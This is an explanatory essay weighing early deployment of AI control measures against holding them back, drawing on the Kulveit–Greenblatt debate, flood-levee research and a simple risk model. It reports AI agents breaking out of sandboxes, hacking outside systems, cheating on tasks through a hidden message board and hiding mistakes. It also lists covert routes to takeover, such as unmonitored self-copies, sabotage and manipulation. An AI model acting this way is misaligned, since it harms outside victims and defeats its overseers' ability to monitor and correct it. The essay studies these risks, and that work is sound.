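# Should AI control measures be deployed early or held in reserve, given that they prevent visible warning signs?

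## What are control measures, and what is a warning shot?

Control measures are safeguards that limit the harm an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do even if it is trying to do harm. They include monitoring, isolation, restricted access, human review and the power to halt a system. They matter more as AI systems come to work as agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves instead of only answering questions. The researcher Jan Kulveit has argued that safeguards which stop small failures may also remove the events most likely to push governments into preventing a large one. Others reply that without safeguards, nobody would find out about many of the small failures. Much of the dispute is about whether a company should install control measures as soon as they exist, or develop them and hold them back until AI systems become more dangerous.

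### Control and alignment

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A system that pursues something else is misaligned. Control addresses the possibility that alignment has failed. BlueDot Impact's *AI Control*, an introduction from a group that teaches AI safety, describes an aligned AI as one that does not want to harm people and a controlled AI as one that cannot harm them even if it wants to.

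A bank hiring a cashier checks references and criminal records in the hope of finding an honest person. It also puts a camera over the counter, limits the cash in the drawer, requires a second signature for large withdrawals and keeps the power to freeze the cashier's login. Finding an honest cashier corresponds to alignment. The other precautions correspond to control, and they have to work even if the cashier is a thief. CSET's *AI Control*, an explainer from a Georgetown University centre that studies technology and security, similarly compares testing an AI agent before release to a background check, which is worth doing but not enough on its own.

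It is not enough because a model's behaviour comes from training rather than from code that developers write line by line, and human experts cannot fully interpret the patterns it learns. A model that behaves well in tests may behave differently in a setting the tests did not cover. Worse, according to CSET, training meant to remove a dangerous tendency can teach the model to hide it, as researchers have shown in experiments.

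Researchers at the nonprofit Redwood Research coined the term "AI control" in December 2023. *AI Control*, the group's summary of its work, counts an AI as controlled if it cannot cause damage even when it is "egregiously misaligned". A developer can test for this by measuring whether a model can defeat the safeguards, without establishing whether it is inclined to. That is much of the appeal, since nobody yet has a reliable way to tell what a model is inclined to do.

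An older formulation requires safeguards to prevent only "unacceptably bad outcomes", rather than all damage. Pace quotes it in an encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The difference matters for the dispute over warnings because safeguards that met only this weaker requirement could prevent a catastrophe, meaning an irreversible disaster such as AI systems taking power from humanity, and still let many embarrassing failures become public.

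### The broad kinds of safeguard

Monitoring means recording what an AI system does and searching the record for signs of trouble. Automated systems do much of this work and alert a person when something looks wrong, because people cannot do it all themselves. Phuong (2025), in *AI Control*, expected that within a few years AI companies would run agents for days at a time, in numbers too large for meaningful human oversight. Isolation keeps the AI system in a sealed environment, called a sandbox, with no route to the internet or the company's other computers. Restricted access gives the system only the permissions its task needs. In CSET's example, which combines restricted access with human review, an agent may propose changes to a company's code but cannot make them permanent until a person has looked at them.

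The power to halt is the ability to stop a model's output. *Control Room*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes a central system that does this within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The 35 seconds don't include the time people need to make that decision, which can take hours.

Much of this is ordinary computer security, except that the immediate threat is the AI agent rather than an intruder. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November, lists alignment, sandboxes, monitoring and safeguards that block harmful activity as layers of one defence. Holding control measures back is awkward because some of them also protect the company from human thieves.

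They also take money and time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of the company's expanded monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. CSET points out that companies racing one another find any such overhead hard to justify, and that the scarcest resource may be the attention of people skilled enough to judge whether an alert is real.

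### What counts as a warning shot

A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that could lead people to take the larger danger seriously. Writers on AI risk use the phrase for events of very different sizes. *Warning shot*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, reserves it for a global catastrophe, though evidently one from which the world recovers and learns. The entry uses the milder term "warning sign" for anything that raises concern, even an exceptionally persuasive book. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay in favour of halting the development of more general AI, does not require a global catastrophe. It applies the phrase to events that could persuade people who are still waiting for more evidence, often by causing harm well short of human extinction.

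For an event to persuade people, the essay requires, among other things, that it come early enough for a response, that it make an impression, and that people blame AI for it. The event must also make them want less AI development, not more, which is harder than it sounds because a cyberattack carried out with AI is also a reason to buy AI defences.

*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a sharper objection, calling the idea of a warning shot "viciously circular". Nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, by definition, so one person may see a warning shot where another sees a trivial bug that is easily patched. Someone who promises to worry about AI once a warning shot arrives is therefore promising only to be convinced by whatever convinces them. The objection seems right about that promise, but it is weaker against a definition that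 uses the word "could", because an event can then be a warning shot even if it fails as a warning. We can check whether it failed by looking at what governments and companies did next.

### Incidents, caught attempts and acts that nobody notices

How much any harmful act can warn people depends on who finds out about it, and the debate often runs quite different cases together.

A public incident is a harmful act by an AI system that affects people outside the company that built it. In the best-known example, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI later named the break-in among its reasons for strengthening its safeguards. The victim of such an incident and the victim's customers may speak about it even if the developer does not.

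A caught attempt is a harmful act that the developer stops or finds before it affects outsiders. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, describes a borderline case at OpenAI on 20 September 2026. An agent in training reached the public internet from a sandbox and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the first question got through, and an employee responded within another three. The run should then have shut down automatically, but it didn't, and staff had to end it manually roughly two and a half hours after the alert. Stan reports no damage to anyone outside, but the case is borderline because the agent was exchanging messages with someone else's chatbot before it was stopped.

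The public learned of this within the week because OpenAI published an account. Other cases have taken longer. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report on incidents the company disclosed on 16 September, in which models, for example, concealed mistakes or looked for login credentials they had no permission to use. The oldest dated from the previous October. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told them that the company was disclosing voluntarily and that the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards.

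A harmful act can also go unnoticed, sometimes for months. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that, among 141,006 test runs, the company found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations, the earliest in April. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) adds that two of the organisations said they had not detected the activity, and that Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

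The effects of these incidents were public from the first day, but the incidents could not serve as evidence until a search uncovered them in late July. Another company's trouble prompted that search; otherwise, they might have stayed hidden much longer. Nobody knows how many similar acts remain in other developers' records.

People who say that a safeguard "prevented a warning" are assuming that the act would otherwise have become a public incident. If it might have gone unnoticed, the safeguard may not have removed any warning, and if the safeguard caught the attempt, it may have produced evidence that would not otherwise have existed. But a caught attempt is not always a warning to the world, because only a few employees of one company may know of it. Some safeguards, such as a sandbox with no way out, may also prevent the harm without anyone learning that an AI system would have caused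 it.

### The choice and who makes it

Early deployment means installing control measures as soon as they exist, while AI systems are still too weak to cause a catastrophe. Holding them in reserve means developing them but not installing them until AI systems become more dangerous. Under either policy, the measures are supposed to be working by the time a catastrophe is possible. The disagreement is about the period before then, and nobody knows when that period will end. In August 2026, OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the level of cyberattack capability that the company's safety framework classes as critical. That is some way from the power to overthrow humanity, but it suggests that whether AI systems are still too weak to cause a catastrophe can quickly become disputed.

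A company chooses between deploying control measures early and holding them in reserve when it decides which safeguards to install. At OpenAI that summer, the disruption from safeguards included a two-week pause in one form of training for its latest models, a hold on its largest planned run of that kind, and the suspension of a significant number of other jobs until they could move to more secure systems. Faced with such disruption, a company may well leave a safeguard out to save money rather than to let a warning through, and outsiders couldn't tell which motive it had.

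Researchers outside a company cannot install safeguards there, but their choices about what to study and publish determine which safeguards the company can choose from. Control research is young enough for those choices to make a visible difference. CSET found no papers on control among the research that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Google DeepMind has since described control as a second "line of defense" behind alignment.

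Governments decide which control measures to require, and in 2026 American politicians concentrated on the power to halt AI systems. According to Stan, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a dangerous system slowed or shut down. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave control of the switch to the companies, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an executive order directing state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works. A government can also require developers to disclose what their safeguards catch, which no company can require of its rivals.

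### What the answer turns on

The choice depends heavily on whether incidents change policy. If they do not, holding safeguards in reserve allows extra harm for no benefit. *Will there be warning shots?*, an August 2025 page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book against building superintelligent AI, describes the response to earlier signs of misbehaviour as "a collective shrug". The AI Kill Switch Act, which Stan traces directly to the Hugging Face break-in, is some evidence that this has changed, although it is still only a bill.

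It matters just as much whether caught attempts become known outside the company. If they become known in enough detail to alarm people, early deployment gives up few warnings. OpenAI told Fried and Sabin that it would publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases involving third parties will take longer, and legal or security obligations can delay the details.

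Lead time is the time between the decision to install a control measure and the day it works reliably. Holding a measure in reserve is safe only if its lead time is shorter than the notice a company gets of serious danger. OpenAI began tightening its research systems immediately after the July break-in, but the automatic stop failed two months later, on 20 September.

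## Why might preventing incidents make a catastrophe more likely?

The case against control measures rests on a guess about what would have happened without them. Kulveit made this case in a few hundred words in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (March 2025), and warned at the start that the argument was not airtight.

### Kulveit's argument

Kulveit considers two kinds of future. In one, alignment goes reasonably well, so AI systems rarely try to do serious harm and control measures have little to stop. In the other, alignment fails, and Kulveit thinks control may do damage, even though one would expect it to be most useful there.

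A misaligned AI that got out of a company and began to gather influence would meet resistance even without control measures, because societies already resist anyone who tries to seize power. Kulveit's example is that overthrowing the Chinese government is not easy. Kulveit therefore expects that society would stop the AI in most cases where a control measure would have, though presumably later and after some damage. People outside the company would see the damage, and Kulveit thinks a "moderately-sized warning shot" of this kind would make serious action more likely.

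A caught attempt would not warn the public the way a visible incident would. A company might endanger its survival by disclosing in detail how close its model came to causing a disaster, so Kulveit predicts statements like "our safety systems performed as designed, preventing bad things". Readers could not tell from such a statement whether the company had prevented a minor problem or a coup.

If this is right, control measures make medium-sized public incidents rarer, but make "ineffective warning shots" and full takeovers more common. Takeovers would become more common partly because governments that get no warning don't act. Kulveit adds, in the discussion under the post, that with control "everything becomes sneakier" and happens at a higher level of intelligence. Safeguards catch the clumsy attempts of weak systems, so the first attempt that outsiders notice comes from a more capable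 system. Kulveit guesses that without safeguards, even quite smart AI systems would make mistakes in hiding what they were doing, because seeking power invisibly is much harder than seeking it openly.

This argument assumes that harmful acts come in every size. Kulveit expects a "basically smooth spectrum of incidents and accidents", with control preventing many of the small and medium ones. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that publicly visible accidents are unlikely until it is too late. If he is right, there are few medium-sized incidents for control to prevent.

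The argument depends heavily on the premise that society would have stopped the AI even without the control measure. If that is true, the incident would have been survivable, and the control measure was nearly redundant. The premise looks plausible for weak systems but becomes less so as AI systems grow more capable, because there will be more attempts that society could not have stopped, and a control measure may be the only defense against those. The argument is therefore strongest for the period in dispute, before AI systems can cause a catastrophe.

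Kulveit does not propose holding measures in reserve, and denies wanting anyone to create warning shots deliberately. Kulveit also makes an exception for isolation built on formal methods or theory, arguing that it is more likely to keep working on more capable systems. So the objection is mainly to safeguards that contain weak systems but fail on strong ones.

### Early failures and weak models

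A plainer version of the argument, called "the control paradox", appeared in 2026 after a run of incidents in which models escaped their containment. Its premises are that models will keep improving and that nobody is likely to solve alignment soon. If so, disasters are inevitable, and it is better to have them early, when weaker models will cause them and do less damage. One or two public disasters might then make people take the risk seriously. The usual response to that year's incidents was more monitoring and later releases, which would lower the risk for a while, but the first disaster would then come from a stronger model.

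This version replaces Kulveit's premise that society would have stopped the AI with the much safer one that weak models do less harm than strong ones. But it also assumes that disaster is inevitable, which plenty of people who worry about AI would reject. Even the "smaller" disaster could be severe, since the example given is the hacking of every bank in the United States.

The author considers it immoral for companies to weaken their safeguards and does not recommend it. Instead, the author advises talking less about containment and more about transparency inside AI companies, and preferring that a dangerous model be public rather than hidden and speeding up its developer's research. The author admits that the whole argument depends on whether an alarmed public would make things go better, and is not sure that it would.

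Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, give the same reasoning a stricter form. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so anyone who hands it over is arranging for her to fall from a greater height. The version for AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will happen.
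2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have reached at that first failure.
4. We should not do what we expect to make things worse.

It follows that we should not provide the safety measures. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle in which anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant has to say which premise is false.

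By a "failure" they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would not count. Premise 2 therefore compares large failures with larger ones and makes no claim about whether people learn from small incidents. In a footnote, they consider an opponent who hopes that a severe failure would end AI development permanently, whereas an early one would be too mild to do so. They call this hope somewhat naive but admit that they have no decisive argument against it. The possibility that early failures are too mild is also a problem for Kulveit, because if modest incidents prompt little response, the incidents that a missing safeguard lets through are the least able to help.

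They also allow for equipment to which the argument doesn't apply. Suppose the climber gets handles fixed to the rock instead of chalk. The handles make a fall less likely and also give her something to grab on the way down, so a fall from higher up need not be worse. Some control measures look more like chalk and others more like handles. A sandbox that the next model can escape is like chalk. The power to halt a system, if it still works when the system is much more capable, is closer to a handle because it limits the damage after something has gone wrong.

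### The dam that holds only small floods

Safeguards can backfire by removing warnings, and Kulveit describes another way in the discussion under the post, using the example of a dam. The dam can contain a river's annual, five-year and ten-year floods, so people feel safe and build houses close to the water. But it is too small for a fifty-year flood, and may even burst and make that flood worse. When the large flood comes, it may destroy more than it would have without the dam.

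People may take more risks because they feel protected. Just as they might build houses by a river because they feel safe from floods, a company might give an AI agent access to all of its code, or a hospital might become unable to run without one, because the safeguards had a good record. This could happen even if the company published every attempt it caught. A critic in the same discussion raised a serious moral objection, that Kulveit was refusing to protect existing houses because of a mistake other people might make later. Whether people do make that mistake is an empirical question, which researchers have studied for floods.

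### What people do behind real levees

When a levee (a bank that holds back a river) stops the frequent floods, people build on the land behind it and stop preparing, so the rare flood that gets over the top does more damage than it otherwise would. Researchers now call this the levee effect, or the safe-development paradox. According to *Sociohydrology*, a review of research on how societies and water shape each other, Gilbert White was criticising America's heavy reliance on flood defences as early as the 1940s.

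There is fairly good evidence that levees encourage building on the land behind them. *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared how fast towns spread before and after levees were built across the contiguous United States. Urban expansion sped up by 62% on the land behind the levees and by 29% in the surrounding counties, so a good part of the acceleration would probably have happened without any levee. The researchers' account of the project, *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, explains that they combined thousands of levee systems with about 70 years of annual land-use data because individual places were so erratic. In some counties, towns grew more slowly after the levee was built.

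Georgic and Klaiber (2022) found in *A Flood of Construction* that new levees raised the rate of residential development by more than 50% compared with areas that had none. The effect lasted for decades, though it faded.

Ouazad and Kahn (2025), in *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments*, found more mixed results for the levees built after the Flood Control Act of 1936. They compared neighbourhoods on either side of the boundary of the protected land from 1940 onwards. House prices rose on the protected side, but population density rose or fell depending on how they specified the analysis. They also simulated two governments, only one of which could commit in advance to letting its levees decay. The government that could not commit built a much larger system, and three to four times as many people moved onto the floodplain. Expectations about future protection evidently matter as much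 as the levee people can see. An AI company might likewise give its models more access now because it expects someone to have better safeguards ready later.

It is harder to show that people stop preparing. The Australian town of Lismore is very similar to the case of Kulveit's dam. In 2005 it built a levee to hold floods up to the ten-year size, and in 2017 the river came over the top. Shortly before that flood, Gissing and colleagues surveyed 50 businesses behind the levee (*Flood levee influences on community preparedness*, 2018). Eighty per cent had a flood plan, compared with 97% in a similar survey in 2002, and about a third overestimated the levee's protection. After the flood, 14 of 15 businesses said the community had become less prepared since the levee was built. But these samples are small, and the surveys used different methods. There was also little demand to build behind the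 levee, most likely because everybody knew that Lismore floods. One respondent had made a plan because the water had once nearly come over the levee, so a near miss can sometimes warn people, at least when they can see it.

A larger survey in Launceston, Tasmania, found that people who overestimated their levee's protection were about as unprepared for a flood as people who knew its limits. *Living behind the Launceston levee* (2022) reports that 63% of 540 respondents overestimated the protection and only 11% had a written emergency plan. It found no significant link between overestimating the protection and having either a plan or flood insurance. The survey tested only those two kinds of preparation, and it could not show how the town would have behaved without a levee.

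*The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* (Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues, 2020) compared two rural and two urban areas along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh that had different levels of flood protection. Population density had grown faster in the better-protected areas. In the severe flood of 2017, 3 people per 100,000 died in the protected rural area and 1 per 100,000 in the unprotected one, although similar proportions of the land flooded. In the urban areas, the rates were 2 per 100,000 with more protection and 1 with less. Each area had only about 68,000 to 160,000 people, so the comparison rests on roughly nine deaths. The researchers advise caution, partly because literacy also differed between the areas.

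A region may still be better off with levees even where they make some people less safe. Nicholas Pinter and colleagues modelled floods of four sizes on part of the Mississippi system, from one expected every two years to one expected every 400. They ran each flood with and without levees, and also modelled levee failures (*Flood risk can be higher with levees than without them*, 2016). According to UC Davis' *Behind the Levee*, the levees increased the risk of damage for a third of the homes behind them, but also prevented $51 million of flood damage a year in the district.

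The levee effect is real enough to take seriously, though it appears much more reliably in building than in preparedness or deaths. Policy can weaken or strengthen it. Ding and colleagues found that it had weakened and then reversed since the late 1970s, which they attribute to American laws that discouraged building on floodplains. But *Evaluating the effects of induced development on flood hazards and losses* (Longenecker, 2019) found that official accreditation of a levee made owners more vulnerable, because it cancelled the requirement to buy flood insurance. A government could make the same mistake with AI if it let companies drop other precautions once they had installed an approved control measure. The laws on floodplain building suggest that the remedy for false security is to restrict what people build behind the defences, which can be done without removing them.

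The flood analogy has limits. The worry about AI is greater in one respect, because money and trust placed in AI help fund stronger models, whereas building beside a river does not make the river more powerful. But AI companies know that stronger systems are coming because they are building them, and they can test their safeguards against stronger models before relying on those safeguards, whereas nobody can stage a fifty-year flood to test flood defences.

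### Wentworth's separate objection

In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), John Wentworth also worries about false confidence, but not because incidents are absent. Control research focuses on scheming, in which an AI deliberately deceives its developers and works against them, and on the first AI systems capable enough to transform research. Wentworth thinks scheming by these early systems accounts for a small part of the danger, and that most of it comes later, from far more capable systems. In his view, the early systems' main job is to help work out how to align their successors.

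In the scenario Wentworth considers most typical, a company asks an early AI system for that help and gets work that looks right but is wrong. The problem is hard and the answer is hard to check, so the company believes it has a solution and goes ahead. A safeguard against scheming wouldn't prevent this, because the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. This objection would apply even if control measures never hid an incident, and it is more about where researchers should put their effort than about when a company should switch a safeguard on.

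Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that these were reasonable limitations, but that stopping early scheming systems from escaping, or from sabotaging research on a large scale, was valuable enough to deserve a substantial share of safety work. Eight months later, Wentworth observed that neither of them had really argued against the other's central assumption. Another commenter on *The Case Against AI Control Research* took a view closer to Kulveit's. This commenter was torn about control work because preventing minor disasters could also prevent alarm, and so lead indirectly to a takeover once some AI was smart enough to get around the safeguards.

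### An illustrative model

How much a lost warning matters depends on several quantities that nobody has measured. The simple model below shows which ones, using invented values.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| R | Baseline risk of catastrophe | any |
| p | Chance of a public incident without control | 0.5 |
| w | Chance that a public incident brings effective policy | 0.4 |
| r | Share of the risk that effective policy removes | 0.5 |
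| c | Share of the risk that control removes directly | unknown |
| d | Chance that the company discloses a caught attempt | 0.3 |
| v | Chance that a disclosed attempt brings effective policy | 0.2 |

Suppose a company holds its control measures back. A public incident happens with probability p and brings effective policy with probability w, and the policy removes a share r of the risk. The risk that remains is

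R(1 − pwr).

With the values in the table, pwr is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, so holding back leaves 90% of the baseline risk.

Now suppose the company deploys early. Control removes a share c directly. The act that would have become a public incident becomes a caught attempt, which helps only if the company discloses it and the disclosure brings effective policy. The risk that remains is

R(1 − c)(1 − pdvr).

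Here pdvr is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.015. If control had no direct effect, early deployment would leave 98.5% of the baseline risk and holding back would leave 90%, so holding back would be better. The two policies are equal when 0.985(1 − c) = 0.9, or c is about 8.6%, and early deployment is better when c is higher. This threshold doesn't depend on R, so people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on it.

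In general the threshold is

c = pr(w − dv) / (1 − pdvr).

The important term is w − dv, the effect of a public incident on policy minus the effect of a caught attempt, discounted for the chance that nobody hears of it. If companies disclosed every caught attempt and governments took each one as seriously as a public incident, the difference would be zero and any direct benefit would justify early deployment. If companies disclosed nothing, the threshold would rise to 10%.

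Someone who shares Kulveit's outlook would choose quite different inputs, such as 0.9 for p, 0.8 for both w and r, and 0.1 for both d and v. Early deployment is then worthwhile only if control directly removes more than about 57% of the risk. Kulveit would also expect c to be low, since society would have stopped most of the attempts anyway. Someone who thinks public incidents are unlikely even without control might keep the values in the table but lower p to 0.1, which reduces the threshold to 1.7%. The inputs are too uncertain for the model to settle the dispute, but it does show which estimates the dispute depends on.

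False security can be counted as a deduction from c. If control removes 20% of the risk but complacency increases the remaining risk by 10%, the result is 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 of the original risk, a net benefit of 12%. With the values in the table, that is still enough, but it would not be if complacency increased the remaining risk by more than about 14%.

The model leaves out time. Measures held in reserve still reduce the risk once they are in place, so c should include only what installing them early adds, which depends on lead time. The model also leaves out the harm done by the public incident itself, and this omission favours holding measures back. Only catastrophes are counted, so an incident in which people lose their savings or their lives appears only as a chance of better policy.

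## Would holding control measures back produce visible incidents?

In the discussion under *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk*, Kulveit and Greenblatt disagreed about the source of their disagreement. Kulveit suspected that it was about who learns of a caught attempt, since a company's safety team might know of one when the public doesn't. Greenblatt thought that most of what control prevents would never have become public anyway, so a company that held control back would get more harm and hardly any more warnings. In terms of the model above, he was arguing that p is low.

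### Where a misaligned AI would look for power

Greenblatt asked Kulveit for an example of an event that control would prevent, that would provoke a strong response from society, and whose risk of catastrophe would not outweigh the value of the warning. The clearest example Greenblatt could think of was a weak AI that escapes and tries to gain influence with almost no chance of succeeding. It would have to be capable enough to escape and grow, and its best strategy would have to cause damage obvious enough to alarm people more than a failed escape would. He thought this pretty unlikely.

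He expects an AI that is seeking power effectively to do things like these:

- run copies of itself on its developer's computers, without permission or monitoring
- sabotage work, such as alignment research or the training of later models
- manipulate people in ways that make a later takeover easier
- escape, and try to take over once its chances are good enough

Escape is the only problem on the list that people outside the company might notice. Greenblatt wrote that the others have "no chance of detection in the wild", so if the company doesn't catch them, nobody will. Greenblatt thinks even an escape is moderately likely to go unnoticed if the company misses it. Waiting also doesn't make the eventual news much more alarming. "We caught an AI running an unmonitored copy of itself" is hardly more shocking than "we caught an AI trying to", but in the first case the copy has had time to do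 damage.

Greenblatt also expects little obvious harm until AI systems have a plausible chance of success, because an AI that kills people before it can win gives itself away. This argument is strongest for an AI that plans well and is patient. It is also stronger if progress is fast, because AI systems then spend little time being strong enough to do visible damage but too weak to win. Greenblatt acknowledged that he might be picturing faster progress than Kulveit was.

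### Kulveit's answers

Kulveit's main answer was that even quite smart systems would slip up while trying to hide. People who expect warning shots often add that an overconfident system may attack too early. Suppose 1,000 misaligned AI systems each estimate how many years they need to prepare a takeover. The right answer is ten, and the estimates are normally distributed around that with a standard deviation of two years. The lowest estimate will typically be about 3.5 years, and the system that made it will attack first, long before it is ready. With only three systems, the lowest estimate averages 8.3 years.

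The calculation treats the estimates as independent, which is generous. A thousand copies of one model would tend to make the same mistake, so the number of separate guesses may be closer to the number of AI companies than to the number of AI systems. A system that knew its estimates were unreliable might also wait longer.

Kulveit, a little reluctantly, gave one specific example: a rogue AI might persuade a powerful user that it is extremely useful to them and in danger of deletion, and the user might then help it escape. Greenblatt replied that this was a special case of escape, and that the world would barely react because the result would only be a modified version of a model anyone could already download.

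Kulveit deeply distrusted any attempt to list the ways AI could fail and reason from the list, and preferred to assume that incidents would span a smooth range of severity. Greenblatt expects a gap in the middle of that range, with very little between incidents that kill nobody and incidents in which an AI has a real chance of taking over.

The incidents recorded so far fit either view. There are certainly many small ones. MIRI, a research institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, collects examples in *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*. In one, a Claude model cheated on coding tasks, apologised when a user caught it, and then cheated again in places that were harder to spot. There are far fewer medium-sized incidents. The closest to a fatal public incident may be chatbots' flattery of vulnerable users, which *If Anyone Builds It* links to cases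 of psychosis and suicide, but those chatbots were not seeking power.

It is reasonable to distrust lists of possible incidents, since the first serious incident may well be one that nobody thought of. But this also makes Kulveit's position hard to check. Without examples of the medium-sized incidents that control would prevent, the claim that there are many of them has little support beyond how accidents are distributed in other fields.

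### What happened with Sydney

The one real case that Kulveit and Greenblatt discussed was Sydney, as Microsoft's Bing chatbot called itself in early 2023. Microsoft opened a preview of the chatbot, which used an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, on 7 February. Within days it was abusing people. It compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler and claimed to have evidence tying the reporter to a murder in the 1990s, according to NBC DFW's *Bing's AI Chatbot Has Insulted People's Looks and Compared Them to Hitler*. In a long conversation with Kevin Roose of the *New York Times*, it said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

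Microsoft's explanation was that very long chats confused the model. The Associated Press had seen the hostility after only a handful of questions, so length was probably not the whole problem. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* announced a limit of five exchanges per session and 50 per day. Some users were furious about the limits and said Microsoft had "lobotomized" Sydney.

Kulveit thinks that the chatbot Sydney "escaped", frightened some people outside the AI companies, and gave an early demonstration of humans trying to help an AI get free. He also thinks that proper control measures would have prevented all of this. Greenblatt agreed, but said that practically any effort to control Sydney's behaviour would have done so. He did not expect more incidents like it and doubted that it had done much to motivate society. Kulveit replied that the incident was representative only in showing that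 weird things happen.

Microsoft released Sydney on purpose, so "escaped" is an odd word for it. The chatbot lacked the ordinary filtering that keeps such products polite. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the Associated Press that OpenAI had done a decent job of filtering ChatGPT's toxic outputs and that it was "utterly bizarre" for Microsoft to remove those guardrails. Companies have strong commercial reasons to install such filters, and nobody in this debate proposes holding them in reserve. We can therefore learn little from Sydney about what would happen without a sandbox or a monitoring system.

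A public complaint about Microsoft's Bing chatbot did not become a warning until journalists had the same experience themselves. On 23 November 2022, eleven weeks before the launch, a user in India complained on Microsoft's public support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) found the exchange still there the following February. Microsoft knew about such complaints, since it had spent months trying to fix the replies, according to The Star's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023). OpenAI had also urged Microsoft to go slowly, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*.

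The Indian trial stayed obscure for longer. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing* summarises a *New Yorker* investigation which found that the trial had bypassed a safety board the two companies had set up. Microsoft at first denied that the trial had used GPT-4 and confirmed it only after the investigation appeared.

Microsoft limited Sydney's chats within about ten days and later relaxed the limits. There were new calls for regulation, and that July the computer scientist Stuart Russell discussed the case in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) used the conversation with Roose to illustrate the possibility that language models form objectives of their own that nobody can discover, and called Microsoft's limit a "panicked response". Sydney therefore had some influence on the debate, though Greenblatt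 seems right that there was not much of a societal response.

### A better test inside OpenAI

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 came more than a year after Kulveit and Greenblatt's exchange, and it tests their predictions better than Sydney does. OpenAI had isolation and monitoring in place, although the models were running under reduced safeguards for the tests, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

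In May, OpenAI's agents started using a hidden message board to share ways of cheating on their tasks. Staff did not notice for weeks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. In early July an outage led to an investigation. OpenAI removed the message board and resumed training, believing it had fixed the problem, but two days later the agents had a new board.

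OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers on 9 July. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose AI was responsible, and that OpenAI said on 21 July that the AI was its own. OpenAI might eventually have found this out without Hugging Face's announcement. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI made the connection when it contacted Hugging Face about exposed login credentials found during its own investigation.

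Much of this fits Greenblatt's account. For about two months the misconduct stayed inside the company, where outsiders couldn't see it. It became public only after the agents got out and reached a victim who noticed, and the Anthropic cases showed that some victims don't notice.

But Greenblatt also said that he did not expect accidents affecting the public until it was too late. He looks wrong about this, at least for accidents that kill nobody. The agents caused obvious trouble when they were far from able to take over anything. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that the AI was trying too hard to succeed at its task. It was not trying to take power, so it had no reason to wait for a good moment. Greenblatt had raised the possibility that an AI with no long-term strategy could cause damage, but his argument about patience doesn't apply to such an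 AI.

The alert of 27 June is the best evidence for Kulveit's argument that a working control measure can remove a real warning. If the staff had stopped the test that day, Hugging Face would probably have been spared, but the public might have heard nothing about agents conspiring inside OpenAI.

Once the break-in was public, though, OpenAI's records supplied most of the detail. Its researchers read the text the models had produced while working, and could show an agent weighing whether to help the others when its own task would not benefit. Without such records, Hugging Face could still have reported the break-in, but outsiders would have learned much less about why it happened. Outsiders still saw only part of the incident. OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse it but limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes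 technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This excluded the events of May and June and the decision not to stop the test.

### Warnings can come only from weaker systems

On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply Greenblatt's point about patience to the extreme case of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. They argue that it would give no warning, because an AI that could kill everyone would not make a clumsy mistake and leave people time to shut it down. Any disaster that serves as a warning must therefore come from a much weaker system.

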